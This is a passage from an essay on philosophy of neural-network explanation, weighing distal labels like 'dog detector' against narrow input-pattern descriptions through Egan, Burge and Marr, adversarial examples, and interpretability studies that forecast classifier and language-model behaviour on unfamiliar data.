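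Frances Egan, a philosopher of psychology, replies that scientists often classify things by their history or surroundings. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed. If animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species. Egan thinks the problem with H-particles is that distinguishing them from other particles explains nothing new. A critic of the description "dog detector" therefore has to show that it explains too little, and can't reject it merely because it mentions something outside the network.

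### Identical networks in two worlds

Suppose a distant world has no dogs. Its people make soft toys, called plushes, whose texture and shape make them look exactly like dogs in photographs. A developer on Earth trains a classifier on photographs that include dogs, and a developer in the other world trains one on photographs that include plushes. By coincidence, the two collections contain the same arrays of pixel values, and both developers use the same starting weights and training procedure. The finished networks are identical. One has an output unit named "dog" and the other has one named "plush", but the names don't affect the arithmetic.

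An attacker now alters a photograph of a cat so that it activates the dog unit. The same file activates the plush unit to the same degree. With distal labels, we would give two explanations: the network on Earth mistook a cat for a dog, and the other network mistook a cat for a plush. But the response came about in the same way in both worlds. A narrow description of the patterns that activate the unit explains both responses, and people in either world could use it to predict the next mistake.

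This supports the argument less than it seems to. A label such as "thing that looks like a dog" also covers both worlds, and it describes what is in front of the camera. The difference between dogs and plushes is irrelevant to this error, but an explanation could leave it out and still refer to things in the world. For other errors the difference is essential. If someone on Earth photographs an imported plush and the network outputs "dog", the output is wrong, whereas the same activation would be correct in the plushes' own world.

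### Cracks, shadows and Marr's theory of vision

Philosophers had much the same dispute in the 1980s and 1990s over an actual scientific theory. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr treated seeing as a series of computations that start from the light on the retina and end with the three-dimensional shapes of objects. He described the retina's own contribution with a formula:

∇²G ∗ I(x, y).

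I(x, y) is the light intensity at each point, G blurs it slightly, and ∇² compares each point's intensity with the intensity around it.

In one dimension and without the blur, the calculation adds the intensities of each point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own intensity. If a thin dark line crosses a bright surface, giving a row of intensities of 50, 50, 10, 50, 50, the results for the three middle points are −40, 80 and −40. The changes of sign mark the two sides of the line. The result is the same whether the line is a crack in the surface or a thin shadow on it.

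Tyler Burge argued in 1986 that Marr's theory nevertheless classifies visual states partly by what normally causes them. A state normally caused by thin shadows represents a shadow, but in a world where cracks normally caused it, the same internal state would represent a crack, even in a physically identical person. According to Altschul's *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem* (2015), the environment that matters in Burge's later work is a creature's home environment, which may be where its distant ancestors lived.

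Gabriel Segal replied in 1989 that Marr's theory gives no reason to separate the two cases. He proposed that the two people share a single narrow content that covers both cracks and shadows.

In Egan's view, the theory requires neither kind of content. Marr called some early elements of vision "edges" and "bars", but he warned that they don't reliably match the boundaries of objects. They are structures in the image, and later processes group them by position, length, width and orientation. If a person moved to a world where different things caused these structures, Marr's account of her visual system would still be true. Egan argues against Segal that a content covering every possible normal cause would be a very long list joined by "or", and would explain nothing that a property of the image doesn't already explain.

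Egan still allows some use of broad content. *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (Egan 1992) holds that scientists who interpret a visual state should usually interpret it by its distant causes, because vision's task is to recover information about the surroundings. The interpretation helps people understand the theory, much as James Clerk Maxwell's picture of lines of force as liquid flowing through tubes helped people understand electromagnetism. Egan has since called this kind of interpretation a "gloss". Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends a larger role for content and describes such a gloss as a way of marketing one's research.

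A follower of Burge would say that the unit in the network on Earth represents dogs and its duplicate in the other network represents plushes. A follower of Segal would say that both units represent something like doglike-looking things. A follower of Egan would classify the units together because they compute the same function, and would use "dog" and "plush" to help people see what each network is good for. Egan's position suits the argument for narrow description best, since it doesn't depend on finding a content that the two units share.

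### Does the computation depend on content?

Egan's position assumes that we can identify what a system computes without first deciding what its states represent. Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, denies this, using the example of an electronic gate with two inputs. Its output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, below 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. If we write 1 for anything above 5 volts and 0 for anything lower, the gate computes "and", because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we instead write 1 for anything above 2.5 volts, the same gate computes "or". Shagrir argues that what the voltages represent helps determine which of these the system computes when it performs a given task.

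In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan responds to a similar example, about a device that moves an arm. She argues that the device's behavior at different voltages fully determines its computation. These facts are causal, and identifying the computation doesn't require knowing what represents what.

Her answer works well for a unit's intrinsic function, which maps every picture to a number. But researchers often describe a unit as on or off, which requires a threshold. The threshold that Bau and colleagues applied to hidden unit 150 was useful because it separated airplanes from other objects. A description of when a unit is "on" can therefore depend partly on a distal label, such as "airplane", even if it mentions only pixels.

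### Labels and normal conditions

We can predict an activation from the label "dog" only if we also assume that the dog is in view, the light is good enough and nobody has tampered with the file. If these assumptions are part of the label, the altered image of a cat is no longer a counterexample, because somebody has tampered with that file.

Scientists who study vision rely on similar assumptions. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points on a rigid body are enough to determine the body's three-dimensional structure, provided the points don't all lie in one plane. As Egan notes, a visual system that treats moving points as parts of rigid bodies will therefore usually be right in a world where most things are rigid. The same system would often be wrong in a world where most things aren't. Francescotti (1991), in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, points out that even a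 theory that classifies mental states only by what happens in the brain has to specify the conditions under which vision is accurate, since nobody sees accurately in total darkness.

The failure of an assumption can explain an error. A stain and a shadow can produce the same contour on the retina, and Altschul describes some cues that help distinguish them. Blurred edges usually come from a shadow, and sharp ones from a change of material or colour. When a spotlight with very sharp edges shines on a pavement, people see the lit part as a different material or colour. We explain their mistake by citing a regularity in the world and the unusual situation in which it fails. We can explain the horse classifier's mistake about the tagged sports car in the same way.

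However, we have to state the normal conditions before we see the failures. Otherwise, we could defend any label, even "teapot", by calling every failure abnormal. We could define normal conditions as pictures from the training distribution, but then we couldn't use the label to predict the response to a dog in an unfamiliar place.

Non-robust features are harder still, because nobody can yet name the regularity that failed with the altered cat, as we can with the spotlight. Saying that "conditions were not normal" therefore explains very little. Step 1 of the argument is too strong, because a carefully qualified label may give people no expectation where the bare label gives them a wrong one. Having no expectation is still a disadvantage if we want to explain what the network does with such pictures.

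### Reproducing the behaviour or summarising it

Running the network gives the right activation for every picture, as step 2 states, but it only reproduces the behaviour, one picture at a time. Adversarial examples surprised researchers in 2013 even though they had all the weights of their own networks and could have calculated the response to any altered picture.

A short, narrow description can also be wrong. For example, "small lettering in the lower left corner" misleads readers about the pictures in which the older horse classifier responded to the rider or the hurdles.

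Step 2 is therefore true of the complete mapping, which explains little, but false of the short descriptions people could use in an explanation. This weakens the whole argument, which compares a short distal label with a complete narrow description. A fair comparison would take a short description of each kind and use predictive tests to find out which is right about more pictures.

### More pictures or more networks?

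The rule that explanations should cover more cases is also ambiguous, because "cases" can mean pictures or networks. A unit's intrinsic function covers every picture but very few networks. If developers train the same design twice from different random starting weights, the two dog outputs will give at least slightly different activations, and so have different intrinsic functions. Taken strictly, step 4 groups each unit only with its exact equivalents. The label "dog" is wrong about some pictures but applies to the dog outputs of thousands of networks.

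Egan concluded that the right way to classify states in psychology depends on what a theory is for. Researchers who want to describe a mechanism, and especially how well it would work in other environments, should classify its states without reference to the environment. Those who take people's abilities for granted and study their behaviour in a particular setting, as social psychologists do, will probably classify states differently.

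An adversarial error seems to be a problem for the first kind of researcher, which favours a narrow description. But we still have to decide how closely two mechanisms must match to count as the same. If the match must be exact, every network needs its own explanation; otherwise, we need a way to decide which similarities matter.

### Failing without miscalculating

Egan thinks a description of a system's computation can explain its failures as well as its successes. Facchin's *Troubles with mathematical contents* discusses Egan's example of a hand that goes past a cup because the motor system miscalculated the required movement. The larger the miscalculated movement, the worse the overshoot, so the calculated values explain a whole pattern of failures.

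A fooled classifier, by contrast, has not miscalculated anything. Its output counts as a failure only by an outside standard, such as a person's judgment that the picture shows a cat. Facchin makes the related point that getting the square root of 75 wrong would explain why someone missed the cup only if 75 stood for something relevant, such as an estimate of depth.

A defender of narrow description can reply that we need the outside standard only to pose the question. Francescotti distinguishes between using facts about the environment to describe a mental state and treating those facts as part of what makes it the kind of state it is. Similarly, we can use people's judgments to pick out the outputs that need explaining, and then explain each output without mentioning cats or dogs.

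A thermometer in direct sunlight illustrates the limits of this reply. Calling its reading "too high" compares it with the air temperature, but we can explain the reading without mentioning the air temperature, because the mercury rose when the bulb got hot. But to explain why thermometers of several makes all read too high on clear afternoons, we have to mention the sun.

### Facchin's argument from shared errors

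As with the thermometers, an adversarial example made for one network often fools others in the same way. Facchin uses this transfer to argue against Egan's division of content into two kinds. Her mathematical content consists of the inputs and outputs of the function a system computes. It belongs to the scientific explanation, along with facts about the system's normal environment. Cognitive content, such as edges or dogs, belongs only to the gloss.

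Facchin argues that if mathematical content explains a pattern of errors, the errors should vary with it, as the overshoot does with the miscalculated movement. Networks that make identical errors should then have identical mathematical contents, or at least relevantly similar ones. But networks of different designs make the same adversarial errors, and even networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights. He concludes that the particular computations do not explain the pattern, because the mathematical contents vary while the errors stay the same.

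Egan allows scientists to use cognitive content as a temporary aid when they don't yet know what function a system computes. Facchin argues that it can't have that role here, because people built these classifiers to compute a function they already knew, one that assigns a probability to each class.

He adds that researchers' proposed explanations do mention cognitive content, and gives two examples without claiming that either is the best available. Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial errors to useful patterns in the data that small changes can reverse, and what counts as small depends on what people regard as similar. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks fail to distinguish looking like a thing from being one, which is a claim about how networks represent things in the world.

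Facchin also considers whether facts about the environment could supply the missing explanation, as Egan's account would allow. He doubts they could, because a classifier's only contact with the world is its input data, and Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer even between networks trained on different data.

### Different weights, similar mappings

The weak point in this argument is the inference that networks with different weights perform different computations. Facchin reports that Egan's explanations describe only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, and different weights can produce exactly the same outputs for the same inputs. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies its input by 3 and replaces negative results with zero, and the next unit multiplies that activation by 2. The final output is six times any positive input and zero for any other input. Changing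 the two weights to 6 and 1 gives the same output for every input.

Separately trained networks seldom match so perfectly, but their mappings can agree about the patterns that matter. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, two rules could each take a weighted sum of the 900 weak features and answer with its sign. One multiplies the first 450 features by 1.5 and the rest by 0.5, and the other does the reverse, so the two weights for each feature differ by a factor of three. Each rule is right about 99.6% of the time on unaltered data, but only about 0.4% of the time if an attacker shifts every feature by 0.2 against the label.

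A narrow description explains why both rules fail. Both give positive weight to the same faint features, which the attacker has reversed. This description covers the input patterns and how the rules use them, but not what in the world produces the patterns. The rules' weights need not be identical, since Facchin's own principle allows for "relevantly similar" mathematical contents, which these two rules have.

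His supporting points are also open to doubt. Szegedy and colleagues used different training sets, but these were halves of one collection and contained the same regularities, so the result does not show that the data are unimportant. Researchers do consider what looks similar to people when they decide how large a change to allow, but the limit is a number such as 8/255, and the network's response to a change of that size doesn't depend on why they chose it. And a feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, need not represent anything in the scene.

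Some adversarial errors don't fit Facchin's pattern. Nakkiran's "bugs" fool one network but not retrained copies of it. These errors vary with the weights, so their explanation should come from the particular network's computation.

The reply is incomplete because two mappings can be similar in many ways. We know which similarity matters in the artificial task because Tsipras and colleagues designed its features, but nobody can yet give a short description of the faint patterns that real classifiers share. Without such a description, saying "their mappings are similar" may only restate that the same pictures fool them.

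We also need to know why separately trained networks end up with similar mappings. Ilyas and colleagues answer that the patterns predict the labels in the training data. A description of the networks alone does not include that data, so Facchin is right that the shared errors call for more than an account of each network's computation. But the extra facts need not be about dogs, because we can explain why many networks would learn the same patterns by describing the training data as arrays of pixel values with numbered classes. We have to mention animals, cameras or the software that shrank the photographs only if we also ask why those patterns accompany class 5.

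### Explanations with the same form as attacks

Adversarial examples also show that a correct but narrow explanation may give people little information. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) compares adversarial examples with counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for a program to reach another decision. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed such explanations for automated decisions, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000.

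Let x be the actual input, f the classifier, y′ the other decision and d a measure of how far apart two inputs are. To find a counterfactual explanation, a program looks for

the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′.

A loan applicant can get a helpful explanation of a decision from a search for the smallest change to the application that would have altered it. The same calculation, applied to an image classifier, finds the smallest alteration that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer, and the resulting picture baffles the person studying it.

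Wachter and colleagues suggested two reasons for the difference. Attackers usually make tiny changes to many values, whereas a good explanation changes only a few. Altered pictures also fall outside the space of real images, so they may not describe a genuine possibility. Browne and Swift reject both. Other researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, which is as selective as an explanation could be, and some altered pictures still fool networks after being printed and photographed. Browne and Swift conclude that the difference lies in what the altered values mean to people, since an applicant knows what an income is but the redness of one pixel means almost nothing to anyone.

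Adversarial examples are a problem for the argument for narrow description, because they give us true statements about the network alone that explain very little. One such statement is that the dog unit would have responded if these pixel values had changed in this way. Browne and Swift imagine a more useful explanation, that a network labelled a picture "building" because a hidden unit that generally responds to hubcaps had an activation of only 0.32. The label would have been "car" if the activation had been 0.87. They accept that researchers cannot yet produce such explanations reliably, because many hidden units have no clear meaning. The explanation would also mislead people if an attacker had changed the unit's activation without adding or removing a hubcap.

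But an explanation can be meaningful to people even if it isn't about objects in the scene. For example, anyone can understand "The aeroplane score would have been lower without the blue strips at the border", which mentions only the picture. Browne and Swift give a reason to prefer descriptions that people can understand, and these include some narrow descriptions.

Even in the loan case, we can explain the decision by the applicant's income only because the number on the form usually matches it. The bank's program receives only that number, so someone who falsely entered £45,000 would get the same answer as someone who earned it. If many applicants lied, "the number entered as income" would be a better description than "income", just as "source tag" was better than "horse".

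### What the "dog" label still explains

The distal label is most useful for explaining why a classifier succeeds on ordinary images. An animal shelter could use a classifier to search its photographs for lost dogs. A list of input patterns might account for every picture the search returns, but it would not explain why the search helps anyone find a dog. To explain that, we have to add that dogs usually produce those patterns and other things in the photographs seldom do.

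Egan similarly argues that a theory of how the visual system computes can explain an organism's success only together with assumptions about its normal environment. In the world of plushes, the same network would compute the same function but never find a dog. If a shelter on Earth began to photograph plushes, its search for lost dogs would return the plushes too.

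## Which description predicts what a classifier does on unfamiliar data?

When two labels fit a unit equally well on the training data, only new data can show which is better. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation model whose training sentences mention male doctors but no other doctors or men, so a "doctor" unit and a "male" unit would look the same.

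For a picture we already have, no description can predict the classifier's output better than running the network. Forecasts matter when the pictures don't exist yet, as when a hospital wants to know how well a classifier will work on images from next year's scanner. The forecaster then needs a short description that covers a whole kind of picture, and the description is only worth the effort if it predicts better than a forecast that ignores the units.

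### Forecasts from accuracy alone

The simplest forecast uses only a network's accuracy on familiar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from neural networks to much simpler methods, and compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on shifted data. They converted each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, the models often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

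| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New pictures collected in much the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite photographs | Photographs from later years | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs | New cameras, networks trained on ImageNet beforehand | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
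| CIFAR-10 | Test pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

Models usually lose accuracy on the shifted data, but when the line fits well, the loss is predictable. Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how this could happen. Suppose the pictures of two classes form two round clouds of points. New conditions multiply the distance between the clouds by α, multiply their width by γ, and push them apart or together along a randomly chosen direction. For a linear classifier in a space with many dimensions,

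Φ<sup>−1</sup>(accuracy on new data) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(accuracy on familiar data),

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the conversion to standard deviations. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data should get about 82% on new data, and one with 99% should get about 95%.

The random push hardly matters, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the classifier's weights. But an attacker who knows the weights can choose the most harmful direction, and the formula no longer holds in that case. So even in this model, accuracy on familiar data doesn't predict accuracy under attack.

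Accuracy on familiar data can also be a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar data when nobody is attacking the classifier. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to find tumours. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%.

On the same collection, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of ten networks for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on images from the familiar hospitals were less accurate on images from the new one. They found similar trade-offs, to varying degrees, in four of five other collections. When they plotted only the versions with ten passes and put all ten networks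 on one graph, the trade-off was no longer visible, which may be why earlier studies missed it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the usual correlation.

A straight line can also hide failures, because shifted collections mix different kinds of picture. Suppose 90% of the new pictures show cows in pastures and 10% show cows on beaches. Suppose also that a better-trained network relies more on grass, which raises accuracy from 80% to 88% on the pastures and lowers it from 50% to 30% on the beaches. Overall accuracy still rises, from 77% to about 82%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that pooling different groups in this way can produce the correlation in real collections.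 To find the hidden groups, Salaudeen trained thousands of models and looked for new examples that the most accurate ones got wrong, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. The researchers excluded examples that were merely hard to classify.

Some methods forecast accuracy on new data without any labels for it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracies lie on a line, the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer lies on the same line. One can therefore estimate how often networks are right on new pictures from how often they agree. But where the accuracies don't follow a line, as on Camelyon17, the agreement rates don't either. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared many of these methods and found that they fail when the new data contain groups that break a strong but misleading association from training. In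 these cases the network has taken a shortcut, so a description of what its units respond to would be most useful there.

### Networks with equal accuracy

Accuracy does not help in choosing between equally accurate networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 networks of the same design on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They tested the networks on altered photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

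| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Their small differences in accuracy on ordinary pictures did little to predict which would do best on pixelated ones. The same happened with much larger networks first trained on 300 million pictures, and with networks used to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The retina networks' accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera not included in their training data.

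The 50 networks had almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 50.9% of its pictures, compared with 24.5% of ordinary pictures of the same classes. A label such as "tag detector" lets us predict which pictures a network will get wrong, while accuracy only measures how many.

These results are compatible with the straight lines. Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy ranged from poor to excellent, so a difference of two or three points barely shows. D'Amour and colleagues compared networks with similar accuracy, which exposed differences in behaviour that the training data had left open. Shortcuts in the data can't fully explain failures, because identically trained networks should then all fail in the same way, and they don't. Predicting how a network will fail therefore requires information about that particular network.

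### Counting brackets or nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could predict what a network would do with new data by looking inside it while it processed only familiar data. They used strings of brackets instead of pictures so that they could state exactly which rules a network might have learned.

Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols of a string, and c(j) the number of closing ones. For a string of length n, the two rules are:

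- counting: answer "yes" if o(n) = c(n)
- nesting: answer "yes" if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The string "(())" passes both rules, and "((()" fails both. The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, so it passes the counting rule, but fails the nesting rule because its third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. The training data contained only strings on which the rules agree, while the new data contained only strings like "())(", on which they disagree.

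The researchers trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, varying the number of layers, the random seed and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On new strings, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 relied only on whether the first bracket was an opening one. That rule would have failed on the familiar strings, so these 18 must have used a different rule for those.

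A transformer contains attention heads, which determine how much each position in the input contributes to a later calculation. Li and colleagues examined the attention weight each head gave to each bracket just before the network produced its answer. In some heads, these weights separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all others. If a head did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, the researchers called it hierarchical and predicted that the network would use the nesting rule on new strings.

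They checked this prediction on the 180 networks with two or three layers, counting a network as nesting if it followed the nesting rule on more than half of the new strings. Of the networks with a hierarchical head, 96% were nesting. But only 68% of the nesting networks had such a head, so the lack of one was weaker evidence that a network was not nesting.

They also compared the heads with other ways of predicting the rule. The scores below are AUCs, the measure Zech and colleagues used for their X-ray networks. A higher score means that a method more reliably ranks nesting networks above the others, and guessing would score 0.5.

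| Basis for the prediction | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A network's depth and weight decay predicted its rule better than its internals did when the behavior of other networks with the same settings was already known. Inspecting the internals was more useful when the combination of settings was new. The general statistics make no reference to nesting, but they predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads, so an accurate forecast doesn't require a description that people find meaningful.

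The researchers repeated the experiment with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question, a model should move "does" to the front, but a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb will move "doesn't". Among models with a head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary, 76% tended to use the correct rule on new sentences. The reported figures imply that about two thirds of all the models did so, so knowing that a model has this head only modestly improves the prediction.

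### Prediction without the cause

If a network uses a hierarchical head to check nesting, disabling that head should make the network follow the nesting rule less often. Li and colleagues disabled the heads by making each one attend equally to every earlier position, and the result depended on the kind of head. Some heads always attend more to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and networks with these heads followed the rule less often after the change. Other heads switch between favoring those positions and favoring the rest, depending on how the string ends. Networks with these switching heads followed the rule *more* often after the change. The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues disabled one head at a time.

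So a head can be a sign of the nesting rule while interfering with it. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, whatever leads training to the nesting rule may also tend to produce switching heads as a by-product. Li and colleagues suggest this, and also that the heads may be useful on familiar strings but malfunction on new ones.

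The opposite effects appeared when the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on new strings. For their predictions, however, they had sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings, and with that sorting, disabling either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule. About a quarter of the heads that switched on familiar strings behaved like the other kind on new ones, so the clearest predictors weren't exactly the heads whose removal strengthened the rule. In the question task, disabling the relevant heads made almost no difference, although their presence still predicted the rule to some extent.

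This shows that a successful forecast doesn't prove that someone has found the cause. Tests on familiar data can also miss effects that appear on new data. Disabling all the heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on new strings were often large. A researcher who looked only at familiar strings might have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered.

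A sign that doesn't cause a behaviour predicts it only while whatever connects the two stays the same. A forecaster who relies on such a sign therefore has the same weakness as a classifier that relies on a shortcut. The heads' score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the training settings were unfamiliar, and it might fall further for networks of a different design. Li and colleagues also needed many similar networks to establish the connection, and someone with a single large classifier doesn't have them.

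### Predicting whether an answer is right

Causes seem to matter more for predicting which inputs a single model will get wrong. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, five kinds of task and tried to predict which of its answers would be correct. One task was to judge whether an item's price falls between two limits. When the researchers changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the currency sign, the model made more mistakes.

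Their most successful method starts with a simple account of how the model solves the task. For prices, the account has two internal steps, which check whether the item costs more than the lower limit and less than the upper one. The researchers look for directions in the model's activations that carry the result of each step. To confirm a direction, they copy its value from one run into another and see whether the answer changes as the account implies.

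To predict whether the model's answer to a new prompt is right, they copy the values from that run into runs on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the familiar runs then give the answers that the simple account implies, the model has probably solved the new problem in its usual way, and they predict that its answer is right. They compare this method with two others. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its own answer. The other trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise correct answers from the model's activations, whether or not those activations affect the answer.

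They scored the methods by AUC-ROC, a fuller name for the same measure, applied here to correct and wrong answers. Suppose a method gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The measure depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so a method can get a perfect 1 even if its scores are poor estimates of probability.

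The table shows one altered version of each task. For confidence and for copying, it gives the better-scoring variant of the method.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Copying internal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, with a different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Finding the name that isn't repeated, with Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Naming a city's country, after examples from Suriname only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
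| Multiple-choice questions, with a misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Withholding knowledge of Harry Potter, with longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Copying internal values scored highest in eight of ten such tests. Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, but they don't specify whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. From an earlier score of 0.75, a relative gain would give about 0.85 and a difference in percentage points about 0.89.

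The probe scored 0.955 on familiar price questions but only 0.63 when the currency sign changed. This drop helps explain why it matters which activations cause the answer. Many parts of a model's activations happen to accompany correct answers on familiar prompts, and most stop doing so when conditions change. The parts that produce the answer are more likely to remain informative. Causing the answer isn't enough, though, because some early-layer activations strongly affected the output but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them the same way whether its answer will be right or wrong.

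The method also depends on how well people understand the task. The multiple-choice questions covered subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the researchers could describe only how the model selects an option. On these questions, copying internal values had little or no advantage over confidence.

### Failures found by inspection

A description of a classifier is especially convincing if it helps someone find a mistake that nobody would otherwise have thought to look for. *Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) maps what an image classifier responds to by grouping similar activations from many photographs and synthesising a picture for each group. One picture associated with great white sharks looked partly like a baseball. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier's output changed to great white shark.

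Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described units with words instead of synthesised pictures. They matched each unit with a combination of concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not", such as "water or river, but not blue". They then used the descriptions of the units that contributed to a classifier's answer to decide what to paste into a photograph of a scene. The answer changed in the direction the descriptions implied.

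*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how a language model places line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break, and certain attention heads locate that break. The researchers predicted that some strings of characters would divert these heads. Inserting "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of changes to computer code, disrupted the model's count. Li and colleagues cite this as a case where inspecting attention patterns led to a specific prediction about failure.

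These successes are evidence for the descriptions, because without one there would be little reason to try pasting in a baseball. They are weaker evidence of how often such descriptions are right, because a researcher who tries 20 ideas and reports only the most striking one has not shown that the other 19 worked. The studies of 180 networks by Li and colleagues and of ten altered tasks by Huang and colleagues are better evidence of how often the descriptions are right, since they include the failures.

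### The terms of the successful predictions

The successful forecasts used quite different vocabularies.

| Forecast | How researchers described the network | What they predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on shifted data | By its accuracy on familiar data | How many answers match people's labels |
| Bracket strings | By an abstract rule about symbols | Which rule it follows on new strings |
| Language-model answers | By the steps of a rule, with names such as "country" | Whether an answer is right for the task |
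| Whale and baseball | By something in the world | A particular wrong answer |
| Copy-and-paste scenes | By things in the world and their colours | A change to a particular answer |
| Line breaks | By character counts and input patterns | A disrupted count |

None of them used a unit's complete intrinsic function, which reveals failures only one picture at a time.

Several forecasts depend on an outside standard of what is correct, though the description of the network doesn't. In the Harry Potter task, the researchers told the model to pretend it knew nothing about the books, then asked which book a passage came from. Naming the book counted as a mistake, although it would have been right without the instruction. In the task about cities and countries, they left out cities whose country is politically disputed, because there was no agreed answer to compare with the model's.

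The description itself may still be narrow. Huang and colleagues could rename the "country" variable "variable 7" and replace the country names with code numbers without changing any score, because the method only copies activations and compares outputs. The distal vocabulary still helped them discover the mechanism and define success. They would hardly have found the variable without knowing that the task was about countries, and they needed to know which familiar answers were correct before they could choose the runs to copy into.

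The bracket experiment is the clearest case of a short narrow description that predicts behaviour on unfamiliar data. Both rules mention only symbols and their order. However, the brackets didn't stand for anything, so no distal description was available as an alternative. Line breaks are similar, because the number of characters in a line is a fact about the text itself. These cases show that narrow descriptions can be both short and predictive when the input is made of discrete symbols and people already have words for the relevant patterns. People often have no such words for the patterns that an image classifier's units detect.

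In the baseball case, the distal label "baseball" and the description "curved red marks on white" both predict the error, because a baseball's red marks and white surface might resemble the gums and teeth in a shark's open mouth. One could separate the two by pasting a worn brown baseball into one copy of the image and a white cloth with red stitching into another. Mu and Andreas's descriptions are mixed, since "water" names a thing in the world while "blue" can describe either the water or the pixels.

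Networks that depend on faint, fine patterns should lose accuracy when blur or noise disturbs those patterns, as most of the ordinary networks tested by Mouton and colleagues did. This is the closest thing to a purely narrow forecast about images, since it doesn't depend on what the images show. But it applies to whole networks and a large family of patterns, and it doesn't specify what any one unit responds to.

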